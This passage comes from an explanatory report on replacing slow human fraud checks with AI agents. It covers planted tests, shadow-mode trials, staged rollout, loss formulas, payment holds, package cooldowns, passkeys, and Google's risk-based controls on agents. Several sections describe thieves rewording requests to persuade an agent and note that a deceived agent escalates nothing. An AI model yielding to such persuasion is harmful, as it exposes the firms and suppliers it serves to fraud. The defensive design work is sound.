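This is the 95% upper limit. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon stopped none of 30 test calls, so together they were probably stopping fewer than 3/30, or 10%, of such calls. The 3/*n* shortcut gives too high a limit when *n* is very small. For GAO's four applications it gives 75%, while solving the equation exactly gives 53%. A process that catches half of all false applications could still have missed those four by chance.

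The same rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of a step that has never failed. According to CIO Dive, auditors posing as technical support phoned 28 people at the Department of Homeland Security and reached eight, none of whom gave up their login details. Even if 31% of the workforce would have complied, eight refusals in a row would happen one time in 20.

When a step catches some tests and misses others, the 95% margin of error is about

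1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

It is widest when *q* is 50%.

| Planted tests | Upper limit on the catch rate if none are caught | Widest margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | ±22 points |
| 50 | 6% | ±14 points |
| 200 | 1.5% | ±7 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | ±3 points |

Two hundred tests are enough to tell a good process from a poor one, but not to rank the people who run it. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needs about 100 images per screener for even a rough comparison of individuals, and nearly twice as many once most screeners score above 90%. A company that spreads 200 tests among four clerks has only 50 for each. It should use the results to judge only the process. Keeping them out of the clerks' annual reviews should also make the clerks less anxious about spotting the tests.

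### What planted tests miss

The score depends largely on who writes the tests. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity training programs don't prevent employees from falling for phishing scams* describes a study in which researchers sent employees of the university's health system imitation phishing emails, which try to lure the reader into clicking a harmful link. Only 1.82% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. A manager who had sent only the first email would have concluded that the staff almost never fall for phishing. Tests should therefore vary in difficulty, and the hardest should come from someone who has studied recent frauds in the same trade.

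Testers also give up sooner than real attackers do. Lee and colleagues deliberately made the attacker in their test weak. A real one could have bought the victim's address and date of birth, faked the caller ID, or asked for a manager. They describe their result as a lower bound on what real attackers would achieve, so the carriers probably caught a smaller share of real attacks than the test suggested.

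The gap is likely to be wider for an AI agent, because retrying takes a thief almost no effort. A test that gives each tester one attempt therefore overstates the protection. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends combining automated attacks, which cover many variations, with skilled people who pursue a few in depth. The testers should also record what the attacker is assumed to know, which tools the attacker has, and what counts as success, so that others can repeat the test later and compare the results.

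Testing also changes the behavior it measures. People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, which is one reason airports plant so many false weapons. If a company plants 200 forged requests among 2,600 genuine ones, a clerk who used to see a forgery once a month will see one most working days and be more alert. The catch rate during the test will then be higher than it was before, and may fall again afterward.

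The company also has to count the honest requests that each process turns away, which is the easier half of the work because honest requests are plentiful.

### Running the agent beside the clerks

A larger company than the manufacturer might handle bank changes the same way but receive 2,600 requests a year. If each request takes a clerk 40 minutes at $35 an hour, the work costs about $60,000 a year, which an AI agent would save. Before handing over the work, the company can run the agent in *shadow mode*. The agent receives the same requests as the clerks and records what it would have done, but it cannot change anything.

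Shadow mode is good at exposing work that nobody wrote down. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to AI agents for smaller companies, makes it the most important part of a 90-day trial, partly because it reveals the corrections employees make without mentioning them. If a clerk rejects a form the agent would have accepted, someone can ask why while the clerk still remembers the case.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work that people and agents share, describes three stages of deployment. In shadow mode, nobody receives the agent's output. In trial mode, the output can go out, but a person reviews every result. In production, the company reviews only a sample and the riskier cases. The protocol recommends recording how often the agent agrees with people, how often they overrule it, and how many incidents occur, and using these records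 to decide when the agent may move to the next stage. It sets no thresholds, because a sensible threshold for an insurer would be wrong for a support desk.

How often the agent agrees with the clerks is a poor measure of how well it catches fraud. If 12 of the 2,600 requests are fraudulent, an agent that approved everything would agree with a perfect clerk 99.5% of the time. A 90-day trial would include only about three real frauds, too few to measure a catch rate. The company therefore has to plant fake fraudulent requests during the shadow run and give the same ones to the clerks and the agent.

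A planted bank change needs some preparation, because the clerk will call the number on file and somebody has to answer. As in the phone study, the company could create its own accounts, in this case invented suppliers whose phones the testers answer. The new bank account on each form would belong to the company, so it would lose no money if a test request got through. Planting the same requests in both processes also shows whether they miss the same frauds. Suppose the clerks stop 150 of the 200 requests and the agent stops 110, including 100 that the clerks also stop. Together they would stop 160, so the agent would add little as a second check.

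If the developers then correct the agent's mistakes, they need new tests, because an agent can learn the answers to the old ones. *READY or Not* (2026) selects the cheapest combination of agent and human review that meets the company's limits on reliability and risk, freezes that choice, and then measures it on cases not used in the selection. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee that, with a probability the company chooses, the selected rule for passing work to people meets the company's quality standard. The method needs only a limited number of expert checks. Guarantees from a sample are reliable when future cases resemble the sample. That is a reasonable assumption for ordinary requests, but not for thieves looking for something the sample left out.

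Shadow mode also cannot show how thieves would respond to the agent, because they are still dealing with the clerks. If a clerk's question makes a thief give up, the log does not show what the thief would have written to the agent.

### Removing the step in stages, with a way back

After the shadow run, the company can give the agent a small share of real requests, such as a tenth, and increase it if nothing goes wrong. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recommends a similar sequence for systems that control equipment, with full release only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the rollback to the old system. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises companies to decide beforehand which of the agent's decisions a person must review before they take effect, which a person can review afterward, and which need no review. It also recommends keeping the agent's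 logs at least until the rollout is complete.

In an office, returning to the old process depends mostly on people. A company that has reassigned its clerks and let its list of suppliers' phone numbers go out of date cannot do it in an afternoon. It should keep at least one clerk making calls on a random sample of the requests the agent handles until the last stage has run for some time. These calls keep the clerk in practice and catch some of the agent's mistakes.

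Each stage has to last longer than it takes to discover a fraud. A supplier who has not been paid may not complain for weeks, so a clean first month shows very little. Even a longer trial may include no fraud attempts. If thieves make 12 attempts a year and the agent handles a tenth of the requests for three months, it will receive 0.3 attempts on average, and the chance that it receives none is about 74%. An agent that approved every request would therefore probably finish the trial without losses.

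A trial also gives thieves little reason to change their behavior. Nine requests in ten still go to a clerk, so anyone testing the company's defenses will usually face the old ones. Attempted thefts may increase only after the last clerk stops calling, when the company has already finished its evaluation.

### What the missed frauds cost

In the larger company's planted tests, the clerks' calls stopped 150 of 200 forged requests, or 75%, and the agent stopped 110, or 55%. The clerks missed the other 50 because they called the number on the form instead of the one on file, or made the change after leaving a message.

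The clerks also caught nine real frauds last year. If that was 75% of the total, thieves made about 12 attempts. With the same number of attempts, the agent would miss another 20% of them, or 2.4 more frauds a year. Each successful fraud costs an average of $80,000, so the extra loss would be 12 × 0.20 × $80,000 = $192,000, more than three times the $60,000 the company would save.

| | Clerks | Agent, same attempts | Agent, cheap attempts |
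|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 12 | 12 | 40 |
| Share stopped | 75% | 55% | 55% |
| Successful frauds | 3 | 5.4 | 18 |
| Yearly loss | $240,000 | $432,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Staff costs saved | none | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Result compared with the clerks | | $132,000 worse | $1,140,000 worse |

The last column shows the yearly loss if thieves make 40 attempts a year because the agent, by answering at once and at any hour, makes trying so easy. The loss rises from $240,000 to $1.44 million.

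Each catch rate is uncertain by six or seven percentage points, and the 20-point gap between them by about nine, if the two sets of results are independent. The true gap is therefore probably between 11 and 29 points, which puts the extra loss at 12 attempts between about $104,000 and $280,000. Even the lower figure exceeds the savings from using the agent. If the measured gap had been 10 points, the company would have needed more tests to decide.

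The general rule is to remove the step only if the yearly saving, *S*, exceeds the extra yearly loss:

*S* > *V* × [*N*₁(1 − *q*₁) − *N*₀(1 − *q*₀)]

*V* is the loss from one successful attack, *N*₀ and *N*₁ are the yearly numbers of attempted attacks under the old and new processes, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the corresponding catch rates. *S* should be the saving minus the cost of the agent and of handling honest requests it wrongly refuses.

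The company can take *S* from timesheets and *V* from past losses, and measure both catch rates with planted tests. It can estimate *N*₀ from the frauds it caught. The least reliable input is *N*₁, the future number of attempts, because it depends on what strangers will do after the change. Other organizations' experience is little help so far. Meta, for example, published no count of attempts on Instagram accounts.

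Rather than guess *N*₁, the company can calculate how high it would have to be for the change to lose money. In this example, the agent saves money only if thieves make eight attempts a year or fewer, so automation would have to deter some of them. If the developers improved the agent until it stopped 75% of attempts, as the clerks do, it would lose money at 16 attempts a year, only four more than now. At 40 attempts it would have to stop about 91%. A manager may not know whether to expect 30 attempts or 60, but can probably judge whether a process that answers in a minute, day and night, will attract four more attempts a year.

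The rule also compares averages, but a company can fail in one bad year even if the average favors removing the step. A company that could not survive three $80,000 losses in the same quarter should require a larger saving than the formula does.

### Forced password changes

Measurement can also show that a step is not worth keeping. For decades, many organizations made employees change their passwords every few months to shut out anyone who had secretly stolen one. Nearly everyone in computer security accepted the practice.

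Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether forced password changes keep out a thief who knows an old password. They used old passwords from more than 7,700 closed accounts at their university, which had required regular changes. Their program took one password from an account and tried to guess a later one by making the small changes people tend to make, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". With unlimited guesses, which a thief has after stealing a password file, the program found the new password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. With only the few tries a login page allows, it still succeeded on 17% of accounts, in fewer than five guesses on average.

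Those figures alone do not show that forced changes are worthless, since the login-page attack failed on 83% of accounts. The researchers also had to crack the passwords before they could study them, so their sample probably contained weaker ones than average. The greater problem is that a forced change usually comes too late. If passwords expire every 90 days, a thief who steals one at a random moment has an average of 45 days to use it, and most of the damage a thief wants to do takes much less time. In Schwartau's terms, the forced change is a response that arrives weeks late and without any detection. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which frequent changes led people to write their passwords down or choose very simple ones. They could not confirm the second effect with their own data, because they had no comparable system without forced changes.

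The official advice took years to catch up. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes its guidelines for US federal agencies, at first only advised against regular password changes. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) now forbid organizations that follow them to require periodic changes. They still require a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password, which keeps the useful part of the old rule.

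An organization that finds a step like this should drop it instead of giving it to an AI agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, likewise suggests that eliminating low-value processes may carry less risk than automating them. Forced password changes are one example. People who have to keep learning new passwords forget more of them, so without the rule the help desk should get fewer genuine reset requests, leaving an impostor fewer calls to hide among.

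## Replacing the protection without restoring the old delay

An organization can drop forced password changes without replacing them, because they came too late to stop most thieves. The clerks' phone calls to suppliers stopped three in four forged requests, so the larger company needs to replace them before an AI agent takes over. It can do this without making every supplier wait two days again, because each of the six ways a slow step can protect has a replacement that takes seconds for most honest requests or delays only the risky ones.

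| What the slow step did | Replacement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Made each attempt costly | Rules in ordinary code, which a thief can't reword a request to avoid | A faulty rule fails every time |
| Limited the number of attempts | Caps on attempts and on changes per account | A thief can use up the cap and shut out others |
| Gave the victim time to object | Notice to the old contact address, then a hold | Nobody reads the notice |
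| Required a second person's consent | A second approver for changes that nobody can undo | Approval becomes a habit |
| Required presence or a separate channel | Proof through a channel that the requester did not choose | The real owner has lost that channel |
| Let a person notice something odd | A person to whom the agent can pass a case | A deceived agent passes nothing on |

### Rules and caps in ordinary code

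An AI agent can read a supplier's form, answer questions and prepare the change of bank account. A separate program should then make the change only if the request meets fixed conditions, such as confirmation from a phone number the company has had on file for 90 days. The agent has no credentials for editing the record, so a thief can't change the account just by persuading the agent. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, a guide to supervising coding agents, calls such checks deterministic because they give the same result every time. It also advises giving an agent's tools their own narrow credential instead of a copy of the user's.

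Enforcing the rule in a program makes up for how easily attackers can try again. A thief who rewords a request fifty times gets the same refusal each time, because the program never reads the wording. But the program applies a mistake in the rule just as consistently, as happened with the missing address check at Instagram.

A correct security rule can still block honest people. Programmers build much of their software from *packages*, ready-made code that they download from public registries such as npm. A thief who steals a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version of a package. Since November 2025, the installation tool pnpm has offered a setting that refuses a release with weaker proof of origin than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested the setting on the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages, and 16 would not install. Fourteen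 of those failures were caused by one honest release, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for users of an older version. The setting would have flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases from past attacks, but the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 through by adding the missing proof.

Many users responded by making exceptions. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public projects that had switched the setting on, of which 37% exempted some releases and 290 exempted whole packages. In March 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of axios, a widely used package, right after a legitimate one. The setting blocked both, but anyone who had exempted all of axios to get the legitimate version would have accepted the malicious one too. An exception should cover only one release or, at the company with the suppliers, one change of bank details.

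Caps limit the damage when a fraudulent change gets through. The company receives 2,600 bank changes a year, or about ten per working day. A cap of 30 a day would almost never affect a real supplier, but it would stop a script that sends forms in 3,000 suppliers' names. The cap has to cover the whole process, since a thief could get around a limit per requester by inventing requesters. A second cap, of one automatic change per supplier per month, would send any further change to a person, which would catch a thief who diverts a payment run and then restores the old account to hide it.

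A malicious stranger can use a cap to block honest users, either by sending 30 forms every morning to use it up or by entering wrong passwords until an account locks its owner out. Organizations should therefore send requests over a cap to a slower route instead of refusing them.

### Notice to the old address, then a hold

A *hold* is a deliberate waiting period before a risky change takes effect. When a supplier submits a form to change its bank account, the agent accepts it within a minute, and the company sends a notice to the email address and phone number it already had. If nobody objects within, say, three days, the company records the new account. Until then it pays into the old one, so an honest supplier usually loses nothing by waiting.

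During a hold, the company alerts the person most likely to recognize the fraud and gives them a way to stop it. By Schwartau's rule, the hold has to last longer than detection and response combined. In the earlier example of a forged supplier form, detection took two days and response took one, so the hold would have to last more than three days. If the notice contains a link that freezes the change, response takes seconds and a little over two days is enough.

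Suppliers read their mail at different speeds. The company can measure this by asking them to confirm genuine changes and recording how long they take. Suppose 60% answer within a day, 85% within three days and 92% within seven. The company's agent, which stopped 55% of forged requests, would let through 5.4 a year if thieves made 12 attempts. At $80,000 each, the losses would be:

| Length of hold | Suppliers who object in time | Frauds that succeed | Yearly loss |
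|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.4 | $432,000 |
| One day | 60% | 2.2 | $173,000 |
| Three days | 85% | 0.8 | $65,000 |
| Seven days | 92% | 0.4 | $35,000 |

The clerks' process lost $240,000 a year, and the agent would lose less than that with a one-day hold. With a three-day hold, it would lose $216,000 a year even if easy access raised the number of attempts to 40. At 12 attempts, extending the hold from three days to seven would save another $30,000 a year, but every supplier would wait four more days.

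These figures assume that the thief can't intercept the notice. A thief who has broken into a supplier's email can delete the notice, so it should also go to the supplier's phone. A thief can also change the contact address first and the bank account a month later, so that the notice about the bank account reaches only the thief. A change of contact details needs its own notice and hold, and the company should keep sending notices to the old address for some months.

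### Waiting periods for software updates

Software developers have tested the idea of a hold against real attacks. Update bots watch the registries for new releases of the packages a project uses and propose each one to its developers. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on Dependabot, the update bot run by the code-hosting site GitHub. That research found that more than half of the update schedules projects had set were daily, and that other software automatically accepted about 8% of the bot's proposals. Half of the organizations covered by Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) had used at least one package within a day of its release.

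When people installed updates by hand, they often did so late enough that others had already found the malicious ones. Update bots removed this accidental protection. In September 2025 an attacker stole one maintainer's login and published malicious versions of about a dozen npm packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The code redirected cryptocurrency payments. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the versions were online for only about two hours, but an update bot can act in minutes.

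In November 2025, the developer William Woodruff proposed that projects wait before adopting any new release, a practice called a cooldown. In eight of the ten prominent attacks he examined, the attackers had less than a week before somebody stopped them (Nesbitt 2026, *Package managers need to cool down*). He estimated that waiting a week would cut exposure by 80% to 90% (Brockmeier 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*).

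Santos-Grueiro's later and more detailed analysis supports him. It covers 12 attacks in which the attackers used stolen accounts or credentials to publish the 41 malicious releases mentioned above. Half of the releases were gone within about three hours. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. Nobody knows when the registry removed the remaining one.

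Both analyses cover only attacks that somebody discovered and described, which makes waiting look more effective than it is. A week's wait would not stop a backdoor that stays hidden for a year, and that backdoor would also be missing from the sample. GitHub concedes that a wait does little against such backdoors or against a maintainer who turns malicious. Datadog expects patient attackers to write code that does nothing until the waiting period is over.

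Waiting also works only if somebody else finds the problem. Cal Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that it turns the people who install immediately into unpaid testers. Woodruff replies that those who wait mostly rely on security companies, which are paid to find malicious releases quickly. Paterson would prefer the registry to hold each release before anyone can install it, and to tell the package's maintainers that it is waiting. This is a better design, because a maintainer who hadn't published anything would know immediately that somebody had stolen the account. According to Brockmeier, the registries had announced no such plans as of April 2026.

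The main drawback of waiting is that it delays repairs too. In *On dependency cooldowns*, the blogger insanitybit (2025) points out that developers often need to apply security fixes promptly. This objection has become stronger now that an AI model can turn a published fix into a working attack in half a day. In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot but exempted security updates, which the bot still proposes immediately (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Readers of Brockmeier's article pointed out that an attacker might present a malicious release as an urgent fix. One of them answered that a security alert would draw attention the attacker wants to avoid.

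A default waiting period matters because few developers chose one themselves. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular projects in the ten months after Dependabot first offered the option, and only 135 had adopted it, most of them with a seven-day wait. One project typed "default" where the bot expected "default-days", so its four-day wait had no effect. The clock can also start too early. Nesbitt notes that for one kind of component, Dependabot counts from when the code was written rather than when it was released, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day wait. In an office, the clock should start when the company sends the notice, and a planted test would show whether the hold works.

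### Delayed bank payments in the United Kingdom

British bank transfers usually arrive within seconds, which helps criminals who persuade people to send them money, known as authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Since October 30, 2024, banks have been allowed to delay such a payment by up to 72 hours longer than usual, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. The bank must tell the customer about the delay as soon as possible and give a reason, as Finextra's *UK payments could be delayed up to three days to prevent fraud* explains. *FG24/6*, from the British regulator, the FCA, sets out how banks should judge their suspicions and use the time.

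Notifying the account's owner helps less here than in the supplier's case, because the owner did order the payment and may still be on the phone with the criminal, who explains away the delay. Verifying the customer's identity doesn't help either. The extra time is useful only if the bank uses it to talk to the customer or investigate the receiving account.

The published results do not show whether the delays work. Another rule, which took effect earlier the same month, requires banks to reimburse many victims of these scams, so a simple comparison of losses before and after would combine the effects of the two rules. The PSR, the payments regulator that introduced the reimbursement rule, says it reduced losses by an estimated £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. Those estimates come from Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which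 covered the reimbursement rule and the regulator's publication of banks' fraud figures, but not the power to delay payments.

Losses to these scams later rose, by 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The rule may still have reduced losses, since they could have been higher without it. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* also raises the possibility that some fraud moved to payments outside the rule.

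The reimbursement rule probably affects how banks use delays, because a bank that has to repay victims has a reason to stop a suspicious payment. *GOP fraud plan* (Pape, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Republican majority on the US House Financial Services Committee supported slower availability of funds but declined to make banks bear scam losses. That would let banks wait without giving them the same reason to do so. Lenders in the Paycheck Protection Program were in a similar position.

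### Separate channels, passkeys and account recovery

The clerks' phone call worked because the company, not the requester, chose the number. Software can do the same in seconds by sending a confirmation request to a registered phone or asking the supplier to log in to an existing account. A thief can still defeat some of these checks. A phone company may move the victim's number to the thief's SIM card, or a fake website may ask the victim for a login code and pass it on to the real site within seconds.

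Passkeys prevent the second trick and are easier to use than passwords. When someone sets one up, their device creates two linked keys, gives the public key to the website and keeps the private key. At each login the site sends a random number, the owner unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The site then checks the signature with the public key. The browser uses a passkey only on the site the owner created it for, so a fake site with a similar address gets nothing a thief could use. Google reported in 2023 that its users took about 15 seconds on average to sign in with a passkey and about 30 with a password.

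Having to remember and type a password burdened its owner but didn't stop a thief who had stolen it. Passkeys remove that burden and should also reduce the number of forgotten passwords help desks handle. But people still lose phones, and many passkeys are copied between a person's devices through an online account that also needs protecting. If the help desk registers a new passkey for anyone who asks, a thief will call the help desk, as the thief at Clorox did with second factors.

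NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which also forbid forced password changes, address this problem. They recognize four ways to recover an account:

- a code that the user saved earlier
- a code sent to an address already on record
- help from a contact whom the user named in advance
- a repeat of the original identity check

The guidelines do not list security questions, such as the name of a first pet, as a recovery method. To recover an account that normally requires two factors, the user must provide two codes obtained in different ways, provide one code and a remaining factor, or repeat the identity check. The service must also notify the owner of every recovery. At Instagram, one link emailed to an unverified address was enough to recover an account. The guidelines bind US federal agencies, but any organization can follow them, and software can carry out most of these steps in minutes.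 Delaying the use of newly registered factors would give the owner more time to read the notice.

### People for the few cases that need them

AWS recommends human approval for agent actions that cannot be reversed, but warns that sending every change to a person leads reviewers to approve by reflex. A company can reverse a change of bank details until the first payment leaves, so holding that payment for approval keeps the number of reviews small. The company might require a second approver only when the first payment to a new account exceeds $50,000. If 100 payments a year qualify, the approver sees about two a week.

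The approver should see the evidence, such as both account numbers and the reply from the phone number on file, before the agent's recommendation. Otherwise the approver may assume the agent has checked everything. If the second approver is also software, AWS suggests using a different model, because two copies of the same model can miss the same problems.

The company also needs a person the agent can pass cases to, replacing the clerk who noticed odd things. An agent that a thief has deceived will have no reason to pass the case on, so some cases should go to the person automatically, such as a second change within a month or an objection from the old address. The person should also check a random sample of requests that looked normal. A 5% sample would be 130 cases a year, or about 87 hours at the clerks' pace of 40 minutes each. A single forged request has only a 5% chance of being sampled,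 but if a thief sends 20, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be.

Whoever handles these cases can also become the easiest person to deceive. Clorox had people on every call and still lost its passwords. The person should be able to refuse or delay a request, but not waive the proof that the program requires before it changes the record. Suppliers who can't provide that proof, perhaps because their office has burned down, need a slower process with a new identity check and a longer hold.

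Australia and its partners have issued joint advice on AI agents and low-value processes, and NIST has begun work on agent security, but detailed standards are still to come.

### Checks that appear only when the risk is high

Google is trying to avoid imposing the same friction on every action. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's plan for controlling what employees and their AI agents can open or change. Fixed rules always apply as a minimum. AI models also compare each action with the person's job, current assignments and usual behavior, and with the sensitivity of the data. The system works out most of this in advance, because agents act too fast for a long analysis at the moment of access. It then allows the action, refuses it, or asks for more proof.

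Depending on what is in doubt, the system may require someone to explain why they need a file, touch a security key, take a selfie, or get approval from a manager or the data's owner. In one scenario, an administrator looks up basic facts about a system that any experienced colleague would know, then starts a rapid series of risky operations. The system blocks the next operation until the administrator touches a security key, which a thief with only the password could not do.

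In another scenario, an agent with permission to read sales reports tries to open a confidential strategy document. Google's older system would allow this because the agent and the employee using it both have valid credentials. The new system asks the employee to confirm that the request is intentional and then to get permission from the team that owns the document. If the employee fails to do so and the wider pattern looks like theft, the system cuts off access. Only a tiny share of cases would reach human investigators.

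The same method can also remove checks. Valente and Zalewski suggest that someone who logs in from the usual place at the usual hour might not need to touch a security key. Security then depends on how well the system recognizes normal behavior, and a malicious program on the person's own laptop would match the usual place, hour and device. So the fixed rules have to cover the most valuable actions even when everything looks normal. The paper describes a plausible design but reports no measurements to show that it works.

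Its best feature is that a false alarm takes little time to clear. Suppose employees and agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them malicious, and a warning sign appears in 90% of the malicious ones and 1% of the rest. The sign flags nine attacks and about 1,000 honest actions. Refusing them all would be intolerable, as would rejecting every flagged job applicant. But if each honest employee only has to spend five seconds touching a key, the whole company loses less than an hour and a half a day.

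### Delays and lockouts for honest users

Even well-designed replacements cause the most trouble for people in unusual situations. Someone who loses a phone while traveling may also lose access to their email, passkeys and recovery codes. A notice to the old address can be dangerous if a woman is leaving a violent partner who can read that email. He learns what she is doing and can use the link meant to stop a thief to cancel the change. An organization that serves the public needs staff who can skip the notice in such cases and ask for stronger proof instead.

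The time saved by automation can cover manual help for honest suppliers who cannot confirm a bank change through any channel. The clerks spent about 1,730 hours a year on bank changes. If 1% of the 2,600 requests came from such suppliers, and each took a person three hours, the work would come to 78 hours. A company that sets aside nothing for these cases leaves the burden to the suppliers it locks out, who seldom appear in its figures.

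New checks can also lose their effect if there are too many of them. Owners who are notified of every trivial change stop reading the notices, which makes a hold useless. Frequent confirmation requests lead to approval fatigue. AWS warns that teams find ways around checks that block them too often, and suggests that scans should only warn on unfinished work but block on the main version of the code.

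Exceptions weaken a check less noticeably, since each one looks reasonable and few people remove them later. *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) reports that Semgrep, a security company, introduced a one-week wait for new packages but lets its developers grant their own exceptions. Semgrep permanently exempted its own packages, because waiting a week for a colleague's change would be frustrating and the risk is low. For an outside package that it had already installed too early, it accepted releases only up to a fixed date, so the wait would still have blocked a malicious version published the next day.
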